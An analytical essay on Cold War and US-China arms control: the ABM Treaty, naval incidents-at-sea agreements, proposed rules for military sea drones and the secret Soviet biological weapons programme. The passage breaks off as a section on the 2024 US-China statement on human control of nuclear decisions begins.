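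The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because of missile threats from countries other than Russia. After a North Korean missile test, and with growing concern about Iran and Iraq, President Bill Clinton tried to negotiate an amendment that would allow a limited defence. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington think tank CSBA, describes how those negotiations failed and contributed to George W. Bush's decision to withdraw. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended in June 2002, thirty years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it.

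McNamara's arithmetic applies poorly to a small arsenal. If a country has ten warheads and the defender fires two interceptors at each, with the same 80% chance of success, fewer than one gets through on average. A poor country may not be able to add warheads faster than the United States can add interceptors. Russia, with thousands of warheads, could easily overwhelm such a defence, but it had no guarantee that the defence would stay small. The two governments still shared an interest in not racing each other, but Washington now cared more about defending itself against small arsenals, a threat that a treaty with Moscow could not address. A similar problem had come up in 1967, when Thompson wondered whether Moscow thought the Americans wanted to deny it a defence against China.

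After the withdrawal, Russia and the United States went on reducing their arsenals rather than building them up quickly, as McNamara's argument might suggest they would. New START, another treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011. This fits Rani's view that the ABM Treaty had little direct effect on the arms race, given that Soviet stockpiles had also grown quickly while it was in force. But this is a weak test of McNamara's argument, because the defences the United States built after 2002 were far too small to stop a Russian attack. A larger system would be a better test, and von Hippel and colleagues note that the Trump administration is again proposing to put interceptors in orbit.

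## Rules for encounters at sea, and China's objections to them

At the Moscow summit of May 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and their navies signed the less noticed Incidents at Sea Agreement on how ships and aircraft should behave when they met on the open sea. The naval agreement limited no weapons and was still in force fifty years later, long after the missile treaty had ended. Since 1998 the United States and China have made several agreements for the same purpose, with poorer results.

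### Collisions and mock attacks

American and Soviet aircrews had been dying in clashes with each other since 1945. Soviet fighters attacked American aircraft that flew along Soviet borders, and sometimes across them, to collect intelligence. The historian David Winkler, quoted by the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018), puts the deaths up to 1960 at more than one hundred. In the 1960s the Soviet Union built an ocean-going navy, and the confrontation spread to the sea.

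*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes how U.S. and Soviet crews steered at each other to see who would turn away first and deliberately bumped hulls. They also aimed weapons or targeting radar at each other's ships, flew low over them, and shone searchlights at the bridge, where officers steer. Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker in the Sea of Japan when it tried to keep them from disrupting an aircraft carrier's flights. On 25 May 1968, a Soviet bomber made several close passes of the carrier USS Essex in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed while attempting another, killing the bomber's whole crew.

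The United States had proposed talks that spring, before the bomber crashed, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, says the negotiators feared that in a tense period one side might mistake a blunder by a ship or aircrew for an act of war. Both navies also had crews to protect. By 1970 the Soviet navy could send more than 200 ships on a single exercise, so its captains had as much to fear from harassment as American captains did. Pedrozo suggests that prestige was another Soviet motive, because the agreement gave the Soviet navy a direct relationship with its American counterpart that the Soviet army lacked.

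### What the navies agreed in 1972

Delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. John Warner, the American navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the result. According to Pedrozo and FAS, its main rules were these:

- Ships had to stay well clear of each other and follow the international collision regulations, the "rules of the road" at sea.
- A ship watching the other side had to keep far enough away not to endanger it. No ship could hinder a formation, or a carrier launching or recovering aircraft.
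- Neither side could simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other's ships or light up their bridges. Pilots could not perform aerobatics over ships.
- Ships manoeuvring near one another had to use recognised international signals, and to give warning when submarines were exercising nearby.
- Each side would normally give three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft.
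- Naval attachés in the two capitals would pass on information about incidents, and the two sides would meet every year to review them.

A protocol of 1973 extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

Soviet negotiators had also wanted a fixed minimum distance between the two sides' ships and aircraft, but the Americans refused. The Americans also insisted on leaving out rules for submarines operating against other submarines, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Both navies could therefore keep following and spying on each other.

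In the terms of the earlier inequality, this meant the agreement imposed only small losses on both sides. Neither gave up much military value; they mainly lost the chance to frighten each other's crews. They also disclosed little, because most of the behaviour in question took place in plain view, and a captain would know at once if the other side had broken a rule.

The yearly reviews kept the rules in force when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, the American landing ship Harlan County was watching a Soviet anti-submarine exercise in the Barents Sea. The Americans counted six Soviet violations in eight days, then two more incidents. According to Winkler, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that Moscow might then claim a breach and demand new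 negotiations, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress. The delegation went, but declined the lavish entertainment of earlier years. The Soviet officers were annoyed and repeatedly said that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

Both sides complained. John Lehman, navy secretary under Reagan, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". Soviet officers had objected to how American pilots closed in on Soviet bombers flying towards American exercises, and the Americans had changed their procedures.

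### What the counts can show

Pedrozo, citing an article by the retired American admiral Eric McVadon, reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. The figures do not show what the navies counted as an incident, or how often the two fleets met. The risk of an incident in each encounter would have dropped by only 20% if the fleets met half as often as before, but by 73% if they met 50% more often. Relations between the two governments were also improving in the early 1970s, so captains might have behaved better even without the agreement.

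The record from years of poor relations is more convincing. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. Relations were poor again by 1985, when Lehman said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. In the abstract of his dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, Winkler says the agreement became the only direct contact between the two militaries in those years, and that the naval channel changed behaviour more than ordinary diplomacy did. Lehman's examples support this because they link particular complaints to particular changes.

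A review of Winkler's later book, *Incidents at Sea*, goes further and says the agreement contributed considerably to the Cold War staying cold. Incident counts cannot establish that, because nobody knows how many of the collisions that did not happen would have led to fighting, and the collisions before 1972 had not started a war.

The agreement also did little when a government wanted a confrontation. In February 1988 two American warships entered waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea, to challenge a Soviet rule that foreign warships needed permission to pass. Two Soviet frigates deliberately rammed them. The two governments settled the underlying legal dispute in September 1989, when the Soviet Union accepted that warships could pass without permission. By then it had a large navy that benefited from free passage.

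### Meetings without rules

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It provided for yearly meetings, normally lasting two or three days, with an agenda that both sides had to approve. It set no rules for ships and aircraft, partly by American choice. Pedrozo, who worked for the Pentagon during the negotiations, writes that policymakers in Washington rejected calls for a version of the 1972 agreement.

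On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about seventy miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot ejected and disappeared at sea. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held its crew for eleven days. The United States said the Chinese pilot had acted unsafely, while China said the surveillance threatened its security. Delegations met under the 1998 agreement that September and December. They could compare accounts of the collision, but they disagreed on whether the EP-3 should have been there.

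The legal dispute concerns the exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from a coast. The coastal state controls fishing, seabed minerals and other resources there. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, states should use the seas for peaceful purposes, and China regards military surveillance in its zone as a hostile act that breaks this rule. The United States answers that the convention prohibits intelligence gathering only by ships passing through the territorial sea, which is much narrower. Tommy Koh, who presided over the conference that wrote the convention, said that the text did not clearly settle the matter but that negotiators generally understood it to permit military activities in the zone. His account supports the American reading, but China can dispute that reading because the text is unclear.

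In March 2009 Chinese vessels obstructed the USNS Impeccable, an American ship towing underwater listening equipment in China's zone. Two cargo ships tried to snag the cable, then stopped in the Impeccable's path, forcing it to make an emergency stop. FAS's *Incidents at Sea* (2009) called the 1998 agreement "evidently inadequate" to the dispute. The two militaries held a special session that August, which the Americans entered seeking "improved procedures" for avoiding incidents, according to Inside Defense. The Chinese defence ministry, quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *End military surveillance missions, China tells US*, said the solution was for the United States to "decrease and eventually stop such operations".

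In 2014, more than twenty navies approved the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a non-binding guide to how ships should communicate when they meet by chance. The United States and China also signed a memorandum that year on rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air, but dangerous approaches continued. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) reports that American and Chinese warships have come within 40 metres of each other, and aircraft within 6 metres.

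Many of the vessels in these encounters do not belong to a navy. Pedrozo found that between 2005 and 2009 most Chinese interference with American ships and aircraft came from maritime surveillance and fisheries agencies, which did not answer to the defence ministry. American officials have since pressed China to apply the encounter rules to its coastguard and to what they call its maritime militia. Hu (2021) rejects this demand in *Why Are the China-US Military Rules of Encounters Inapplicable to Coast Guards?*. Rules that cover only navies may do little more than shift the harassment to other vessels.

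The meetings have been easy to interrupt. Each side blamed the other when the 2020 meeting did not take place, according to the South China Morning Post. The two sides talked by video in December 2021. In August 2022 China cancelled the meetings to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. The meetings resumed in Honolulu in April 2024, after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restore direct military talks, according to the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024).

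In 1980 the Americans attended their scheduled meeting in Moscow because they wanted a place to raise complaints. China's decision to cancel talks with the United States in 2022 suggests that it thought the talks mattered more to Washington than to Beijing, since cancelling them would otherwise have been a poor way to punish the Americans.

The United States and China still describe the problem differently. After talks in Shanghai in April 2025, the American statement carried by Marine Link's *US, Chinese Military Officials Discuss Safety* (2025) said the talks were about reducing "unsafe and unprofessional" Chinese actions. China Daily's *China, US hold maritime military security talks in Shanghai* (2025) reported a Chinese warning that American reconnaissance and exercises could cause misunderstandings. But when the two sides met in Hawaii in May 2026, they reviewed how each had carried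 out the 2014 rules and agreed that good communication helps front-line troops avoid miscalculation, according to The Standard's *Chinese, US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety*.

### Why safety might favour the intruder

In public, Chinese officials mostly make legal arguments and blame the United States. They say that American ships and aircraft create the danger by coming close to China, and that it will end when those ships and aircraft leave. Official statements seldom spell out another argument that fits this position. If surveillance flights near China are risky, American commanders will order fewer of them or keep them further away. Rules that make the flights safe remove that restraint, so more foreign aircraft listen to China's radars and more foreign ships track its submarines. The danger therefore gives China some leverage, in Schelling's sense, over a stronger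 navy.

China's argument is no more cynical than deterrence in general. American surveillance harms China because it would help the United States fight a war against it. Safety rules would also benefit China less than the United States. In 1972 the US and Soviet navies followed each other around the world, so rules protected both sides' spying. China has sent far fewer ships and aircraft to watch the American coast than the United States has sent to watch China's, so rules would mostly protect American surveillance.

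An example with invented numbers shows when China would be right to refuse such rules. Suppose the United States carries out 1,000 missions a year near China, each with a one in 10,000 chance of ending in a deadly collision, and rules would cut that chance to one in 40,000. China puts the harm from a collision, including the risk of war, at 1,000 units. It puts the harm from each additional mission at 0.2 units, which counts toward M, the military value given up.

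| Extra missions a year because of the rules | Expected collisions a year (0.1 without rules) | China's gain from fewer collisions | China's loss from extra surveillance | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 75 | 0 | +75 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 70 | 40 | +30 |
| 500 | 0.0375 | 62.5 | 100 | −37.5 |

On these figures, China should accept the rules unless they would increase American missions by more than a third. Even if the rules added no missions, China should refuse them if it valued the general caution that danger creates among American commanders at more than 75. It could value that caution so highly if its leaders expected it to matter in a crisis over Taiwan.

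The American reply is that danger has not reduced the missions, which puts China in the first row of the table. The strongest evidence is that the United States was flying surveillance missions off China again by May 2001, the month after the collision that killed a Chinese pilot. Pedrozo describes Chinese interceptions of such flights as frequent over the following decade, so the flights cannot have been rare. If danger does not deter the missions, China bears its share of the risk and gets nothing for it.

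China's behaviour partly supports this. Pedrozo, a critic of Beijing, found that after 2001 Chinese air force pilots intercepted American aircraft much more safely and professionally. Their commanders had apparently decided that they also wanted to avoid another collision. This change came before the two countries had agreed on any rules, which is another reason to be cautious about crediting the 1972 agreement with all of the improvement between Americans and Soviets.

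But the collision shows only that one accident did not stop the flights. Constant danger might still affect how many there are or how close they come. Washington does sometimes respond to pressure. In 2010 it held an aircraft carrier back from the Yellow Sea after Beijing objected, although it was responding to a diplomatic protest, not a risk of collision. Comparing records of American missions with the years in which Chinese interceptions were most dangerous would help show whether danger changes how the United States flies.

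Combining the rules with a limit on surveillance would directly address China's objection. The United States has refused this for the same reason it refused the Soviet proposal for a minimum distance. Pedrozo expects that China would use any agreed distance to cut the surveillance missions further, until they stopped. He also opposes a version of the 1972 agreement with China, partly because he thinks it would raise the Chinese navy's standing and help it win a bigger share of the defence budget. Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, said in 2011 that the existing rules of the road were enough, and that a separate agreement would almost define the relationship as one in which the two countries could not follow normal international practice. American reluctance is therefore part of the reason there is no such agreement, though Chinese objections usually get the blame.

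China's calculation could change as its navy sails farther from home. A country whose ships operate off Hawaii or in the Mediterranean wants protection for them, and even Pedrozo thinks China might then revise its view of the law, as the Soviet Union did in 1989.

### Ships and aircraft with nobody aboard

In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for military ships, aircraft and vehicles that choose some of their own actions. It would set rules for how these systems behave near another country's forces. States could give notice before sending them into disputed areas, and officers would need a way to ask about what a machine had done, perhaps over a hotline. The agreement would have to be in writing but would not have to be legally binding.

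The best rules would be those that neither side gains by breaking. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a state could announce that its drones will never fire first but will fire back. An opponent who does not want a fight then has no reason to shoot. The rule depends on the drone correctly detecting that it has been fired at, because a false alarm would cause it to fire first.

An agreement on how drones behave at sea looks easier to verify than most arms control agreements. No government will show a rival the software that controls its drones, but anyone nearby can see whether a drone keeps its distance. Such an agreement would therefore require little disclosure, like the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement.

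It would be much harder to work out why a drone had broken the rules. When a Soviet captain steered at an American ship, the Americans could assume the move was deliberate and ask the Soviet navy to restrain him. A drone might make the same turn because a commander ordered it, because its programmers had not foreseen the situation, because it had broken down, or because an outsider had fed it false data. Anthony and colleagues report that in 2017 at least twenty ships near the Russian port of Novorossiysk received false positions, 32 kilometres from their real ones.

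Suppose, with invented numbers, that a captain sees a 20% chance that the other government has ordered its forces to harass him. With such orders, both crewed ships and drones come dangerously close in 80% of encounters. Without them, crewed ships do so in 5% of encounters and drones in 40%, because of faults or odd programming. The captain should then raise his estimate of hostile orders to 80% after a dangerous approach by a crewed ship, but only to about 33% after one by a drone.

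That uncertainty might calm a confrontation, since it gives the captain a reason not to shoot. But it also gives a government that wants to harass its rival an excuse. One remedy would be to hold states responsible for what their drones do, whatever the cause. Officers at a yearly review could then discuss whether a drone broke a rule, which they can establish, without discussing whether anyone intended it.

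Horowitz and Scharre worried that a machine could not interpret an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". AI systems have become much better at following broad instructions since 2021, but that does not help a rival captain, who cannot see what instructions the machine received. It also does not help if controllers lose contact with the machine and cannot recall it after a ceasefire. Paint, lights or radio signals could show how much autonomy a vessel has, but a rival would have to trust them, and a state could mark a remotely steered boat as autonomous to disown its actions.

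It is also unclear which existing rules cover sea drones. The law of the sea defines a warship partly by its crew, and RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, concludes that a drone cannot meet the definition. The article *From technology to law* notes that the meaning of "manned" is disputed. The United States, in its naval handbook, seeks warship status for sea drones, which would make them immune from seizure. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, published by the Chinese think tank SCSPI, calls this an egregious attempt to make international law unilaterally. A new agreement could avoid this dispute by listing the vessels it covers without calling them warships.

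Drones may also weaken the motive for an agreement. Both navies wanted rules in 1972 partly because crews were at risk, but a collision between two drones kills nobody. Baker (2025), in *Caught in the Undertow*, expects cheap, stealthy, uncrewed vessels to make harassment short of war more attractive. She also warns that a state may misjudge its opponent's response, so that a minor provocation escalates unexpectedly. Governments could easily underestimate the danger until a drone hits a crewed ship.

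China's objection would apply to drones too, because safety rules would protect American drones that spy on its coast. Horowitz and Scharre also mention keeping autonomous systems out of other countries' exclusive economic zones. That would give China much of what it has sought since 2001, but the United States would have to accept a kind of limit on drones that it has always refused for crewed ships and aircraft.

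Some Chinese officers have shown interest in confidence-building measures with the United States. In a February 2020 article, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel, called for such measures to include military AI and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* describes an unofficial dialogue, run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, in which American and Chinese experts have discussed military AI since 2019.

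Governments have taken more general steps. The US State Department issued a declaration on responsible military use of AI, which sets out norms rather than rules for encounters. CNAS's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023) urged the department to develop the declaration with allies. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats as a confidence-building measure without verification or enforcement. Officers might use such a channel to ask why a drone had come so close, but they would still need agreed rules to judge the answer.

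## The biological weapons ban and the secret Soviet programme

A captain at sea could usually see when the other navy broke the 1972 rules, but violations of a biological weapons ban are harder to detect because a laboratory that grows anthrax for weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. In November 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons, which use bacteria, viruses and other disease agents to harm people, animals or crops. In April 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and other countries in signing a treaty to ban them. By then the Soviet leadership had secretly approved a huge expansion of its own programme.

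### Why Nixon gave the weapons up

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, came across the American programme in 1963 while working for the government's arms control agency. In the Statecraft interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalls that a colonel at Fort Detrick, the army's germ warfare centre, showed him a seven-storey building where the army made anthrax spores. When Meselson asked why, the colonel said the spores would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

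Meselson thought the best reason to get rid of biological weapons was that they were cheap. Nuclear weapons were so expensive that few countries could afford them, which suited the United States. A cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly help poorer states, and an American programme would show them that it could be built. He made this case in papers for Henry Kissinger, a friend from Harvard who became Nixon's national security adviser in 1969.

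The weapons also had little military appeal for a country with a large nuclear arsenal. According to Meselson, the armed services were reluctant to buy any, partly because planners seldom knew what dose would infect a person and so could not work out how many aircraft to send. They had good figures for one disease, tularemia, because conscientious objectors had volunteered to be infected, but as far as he knows the Air Force still didn't buy the tularemia weapon.

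The U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a set of summaries of official papers, shows that the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review in 1969. On 25 November Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work to defensive research. He kept chemical weapons for retaliation, as the department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* records. Nixon (1969) assured Americans that the change would not expose them to surprise by a less restrained enemy, so his decision did not depend on what Moscow did.

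Some of the public American reasoning may have been insincere. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that secret American field trials had shown that germ weapons could kill on a massive scale, and argues that Nixon was misleading other countries by suggesting that the weapons were not worth the effort. The Americans could consistently call the weapons useless and still worry about their spread, since a weapon can be redundant for a nuclear power but valuable to a state without nuclear weapons. But a rival could reasonably wonder why they worried so much about a weapon they called useless.

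### A treaty without inspectors

In theory, the reasoning applied equally to the Soviet Union. It had a large nuclear arsenal, and it too would lose some of its advantage if weaker countries acquired a cheap substitute. Nixon backed a British draft treaty against biological weapons, which until then only Canada had supported, and said he hoped other nations would follow.

The Soviet Union at first opposed the British draft. It and its allies wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together and, according to a United Nations record, presented their own proposal as a way to strengthen international security. Moscow changed its position in 1971 and negotiated the final text with Washington. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) notes that the two governments removed a ban on research and the British provisions for on-site verification.

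The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It prohibits states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring biological weapons. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

American officials could accept a treaty without inspectors because they had already given up the weapons for their own reasons. If the weapons were of little use to a nuclear power, the United States also had little to lose from Soviet cheating. *Biological Weapons Disarmament*, a paper in Meselson's archive written after the treaty took effect, says that the American renunciation and the treaty had essentially ended fears of a drift towards germ warfare. It also says that nobody knew whether other countries had such weapons.

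### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme since 1928. According to Leitenberg, the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved its expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the treaty was ready to sign. A new organisation, Biopreparat, ran much of the work while posing as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health also had their own facilities.

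The programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, and a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the plants were ready for a major war, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of receiving the order. By 1990 the Soviet military had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them.

The expanded programme used genetic engineering, which scientists in the West were just developing. Its researchers tried to make germs that resisted antibiotics or escaped the usual diagnostic tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes one project that aimed to hide a virus inside a bacterium, so that a doctor who killed the bacterium with antibiotics would release the virus. The results were less advanced than the plans, and in 1990 the stockpiles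 still held no genetically modified germs.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military production plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and the wind carried them over part of the city and six villages. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson later led a team of scientists to the city, and they published their findings in *Science* in 1994. They counted at least 66 deaths and found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the plant, a pattern that contaminated meat could not explain. Long before that, the Soviet authorities had moved production to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan.

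### Did Soviet planners think the weapons useful?

The records that would explain the Soviet decision of 1969–71 are still closed. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) relies mainly on scientists and managers from Biopreparat, some of whom defected. They knew what their laboratories did, but they lacked the clearance to know how the leadership had reached its decisions or planned to use the weapons. Their accounts of strategy came from military colleagues and their own guesses.

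Many of them thought the main target was China. The Soviet Union and China had fought on their border in 1969, and Soviet generals worried about China's huge population. Others described planned attacks on Americans who had survived a nuclear war. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that waves of plague were to follow the bombs on American cities.

The weapons fit the Chinese explanation better than the American one. Leitenberg, who co-wrote the book described in that report with Zilinskas, says that the Soviet military developed spray tanks for medium bombers and air-dropped munitions carrying bomblets. Neither could reach the United States, apart from Alaska. He found no evidence of a biological warhead for a long-range missile. Europe and China were within range, so Soviet planners may have seen uses for these weapons that American plans did not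 include.

The Soviet military was divided over its biological weapons programme. Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist, recalled that the programme had achieved so little by the late 1960s that commanders considered ending it. Some officers thought that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Their view was close to the American one, and Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's announcement may have strengthened it. These officers might therefore have been receptive to the American argument, but supporters of the programme prevailed.

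Part of the reason is that the argument was about to go out of date. Soviet officers who doubted the weapons were judging germs found in nature, but the programme's supporters could now promise germs designed for war. These were more attractive because they might surprise an enemy. A successful ban could make a secret arsenal more valuable, because a country that believed nobody had such weapons would be badly prepared to defend against them.

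### Scientists and generals with something to gain

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to Brezhnev, probably did more than anyone to win the argument for biological weapons. Soviet biology was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up, and he reportedly said that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

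Zilinskas concedes that the quotation may be apocryphal, but almost all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the most influential advocate. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first scientist to defect from the programme, said that Ovchinnikov had sent the Central Committee a memorandum urging it to use the new biology for weapons, but Pasechnik had never read it and was repeating what friends had told him. A later director of Ovchinnikov's institute also credited Ovchinnikov with persuading the leadership, though the director called the work "biosecurity".

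Ovchinnikov's main military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and needed arguments against colleagues who wanted to close it. Brezhnev disliked military questions and left them largely to the defence ministry, which could benefit from exaggerating foreign threats, as its intelligence officers often did.

An appeal to the Soviet Union's overall interest was unlikely to influence a decision made this way, because many of the people involved would gain from a new programme even if the country did not. Witness testimony supports this explanation better than the others, since the scientists had seen how their own institutions won money and influence. It is better at explaining how the programme gained backing than why the leadership risked breaking a treaty.

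### What the Soviet Union believed about the Americans

The interviewed scientists all said they had attended briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service, on secret American weapons work. Instructors told them that the United States still had an offensive programme and that the Soviet Union therefore needed one too. Some of the scientists dismissed this as a crude appeal to patriotism. The state wanted its staff to believe the claim, but the briefings do not establish whether Soviet leaders believed it themselves.

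Soviet suspicion of the United States had a real basis before 1969. The American historian and former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff found a reference in a Soviet archive index to a secret decree of August 1967 that called for preparations to match the American chemical and biological programmes, which existed at the time. Garthoff could not obtain the decree itself.

American intelligence gave Moscow a reason to doubt Nixon's renunciation. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, names the agent as Dmitri Polyakov, a general in Soviet military intelligence. According to Leitenberg, the National Security Council and the CIA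 learned about these messages only in early 1971, and the operation ended by mid-year.

One part of the American government was therefore undermining another. Meselson says Nixon extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, because of a passage about the president's authority and credibility. Nixon's critics had asked how he could give up nerve gas and keep botulism. Meanwhile, American agents were telling the Soviet Union that he had not given up germ weapons. An intelligence service is likely to trust a secret report from its own general more than a foreign president's speech.

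It is much less clear that the deception changed Soviet policy. According to the FAS summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 book, it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. In 2014, after interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He notes that Soviet intelligence never found a site for the supposed American work, and that the Central Committee papers he obtained do not mention the deception.

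Those papers date from 1986 to 1992, at least fifteen years after the decision, so what they leave out proves little. The false messages could also have influenced the decision, because they reached Moscow while Soviet leaders were considering whether to expand the programme. Leitenberg's interviews are the best evidence available, and they suggest that the programme would have grown anyway. The deception probably did its damage by helping the programme's supporters answer anyone who believed Nixon.

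American openness might have helped, but it came after the Soviet leadership had approved the expansion of its own biological weapons programme. In August 1972 a delegation led by the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. The conversion had hardly begun, and seeing empty buildings could not rule out that the work had moved elsewhere.

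### When a ban is worth signing and breaking

The Soviet Union could sincerely want other countries to give up biological weapons while keeping its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it values such a ban at 30 units and a secret arsenal at 10, and that its leaders put the chance of discovery at 10%. If the world discovered the arsenal, the ban would collapse and the Soviet Union would lose those 30 units, plus another 30 from damaged relations. The expected loss from cheating is therefore 6 units, which is less than the 10 it gains from the arsenal.

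| Soviet choice | Value of the ban | Value of the arsenal | Expected cost of discovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign and comply | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Sign and cheat | 30 | 10 | 6 | 34 |
| Refuse, so that there is no ban | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Persuading the Soviet Union that the ban was twice as valuable would not have been enough, because the expected loss from discovery would have risen only from 6 to 9, still less than the arsenal's value of 10. Raising the chance of discovery to 20% would have worked, since the expected loss would then have been 12.

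The American argument that biological weapons were cheap gave Moscow a good reason to stop other countries from acquiring them. It did not give Moscow a reason to forgo a secret programme, which would teach poorer states nothing as long as it stayed secret. The argument that the weapons were useless did address cheating. If Soviet leaders had valued the arsenal at 2 instead of 10, they would have had no reason to cheat, even with a low chance of discovery. American officials had good grounds for thinking the weapons were worth little to the United States, but they were wrong to expect the Soviet Union to reach the same conclusion.

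Soviet leaders were right to think discovery unlikely. FAS quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's judgement that Western intelligence on the programme in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value". Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* says that its full extent came to light only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. The low risk of discovery explains how the Soviet Union could cheat, but not its motive for doing so.

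American officials suspected a weapons accident soon after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, but they could not prove it without access to the site. The Soviet Union kept denying the accident and continued the programme for more than a decade.

Meselson still thinks a treaty without verification is worth having. He credits a Soviet arms negotiator with the argument that when a committee discusses whether to build forbidden weapons, someone from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen if other countries find out. Exposure could ruin other negotiations, because leaders need to believe one another.

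Appealing to a state's own interests works only if someone involved in the decision can argue that a violation is not worth the risk. The Soviet biological weapons programme was more secret than the nuclear one, and very few civilian officials had clearance to know about it. This secrecy protected the programme from officials who might have made that argument. The treaty did disadvantage the Soviet Union in one way, because it could no longer use the weapons openly to deter anyone.

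### Denial, admission and denial again

After Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989, the British and American governments had an insider's account to put to the Soviet leadership. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when President George H. W. Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher or their senior officials pressed Soviet leaders to close the programme. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, though Politburo papers show that he knew about it.

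The archival evidence is strongest for this period. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal documents in which the leadership debated how to keep the programme hidden. They confirm that senior politicians took part in the concealment. They also cast some doubt on the idea that leaders avoid lying to each other, since Gorbachev was seeking Western cooperation on many other matters at the time. He was also losing control of his country, and military officials were misleading him about the programme.

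In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the convention by running an offensive programme. He ordered it to end and promised to dismiss the officials responsible, but they kept their posts. That September, after more defections, Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to allow visits to its military biological sites. Russian negotiators stalled over the details until the talks ended in 1996.

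Western governments had more success with the civilian institutes. American and European programmes paid to convert former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities to peaceful work, which gave outsiders access and good evidence that the conversion was real. Scientists who had turned to weapons partly to get money for biology now had another source of funds. The defence ministry's three main laboratories stayed closed to outsiders. After Vladimir Putin came to power at the end of 1999, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission and again said that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

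## The 2024 US-Chinese statement on AI and the decision to use nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement, like the Biological Weapons Convention, included no inspections. Soviet leaders had wanted the biological weapons they promised to give up, but neither the American nor the Chinese government had shown any wish to let a computer start a nuclear war. Even so, American officials needed more than a year to get China's agreement.

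### Where AI could enter nuclear command

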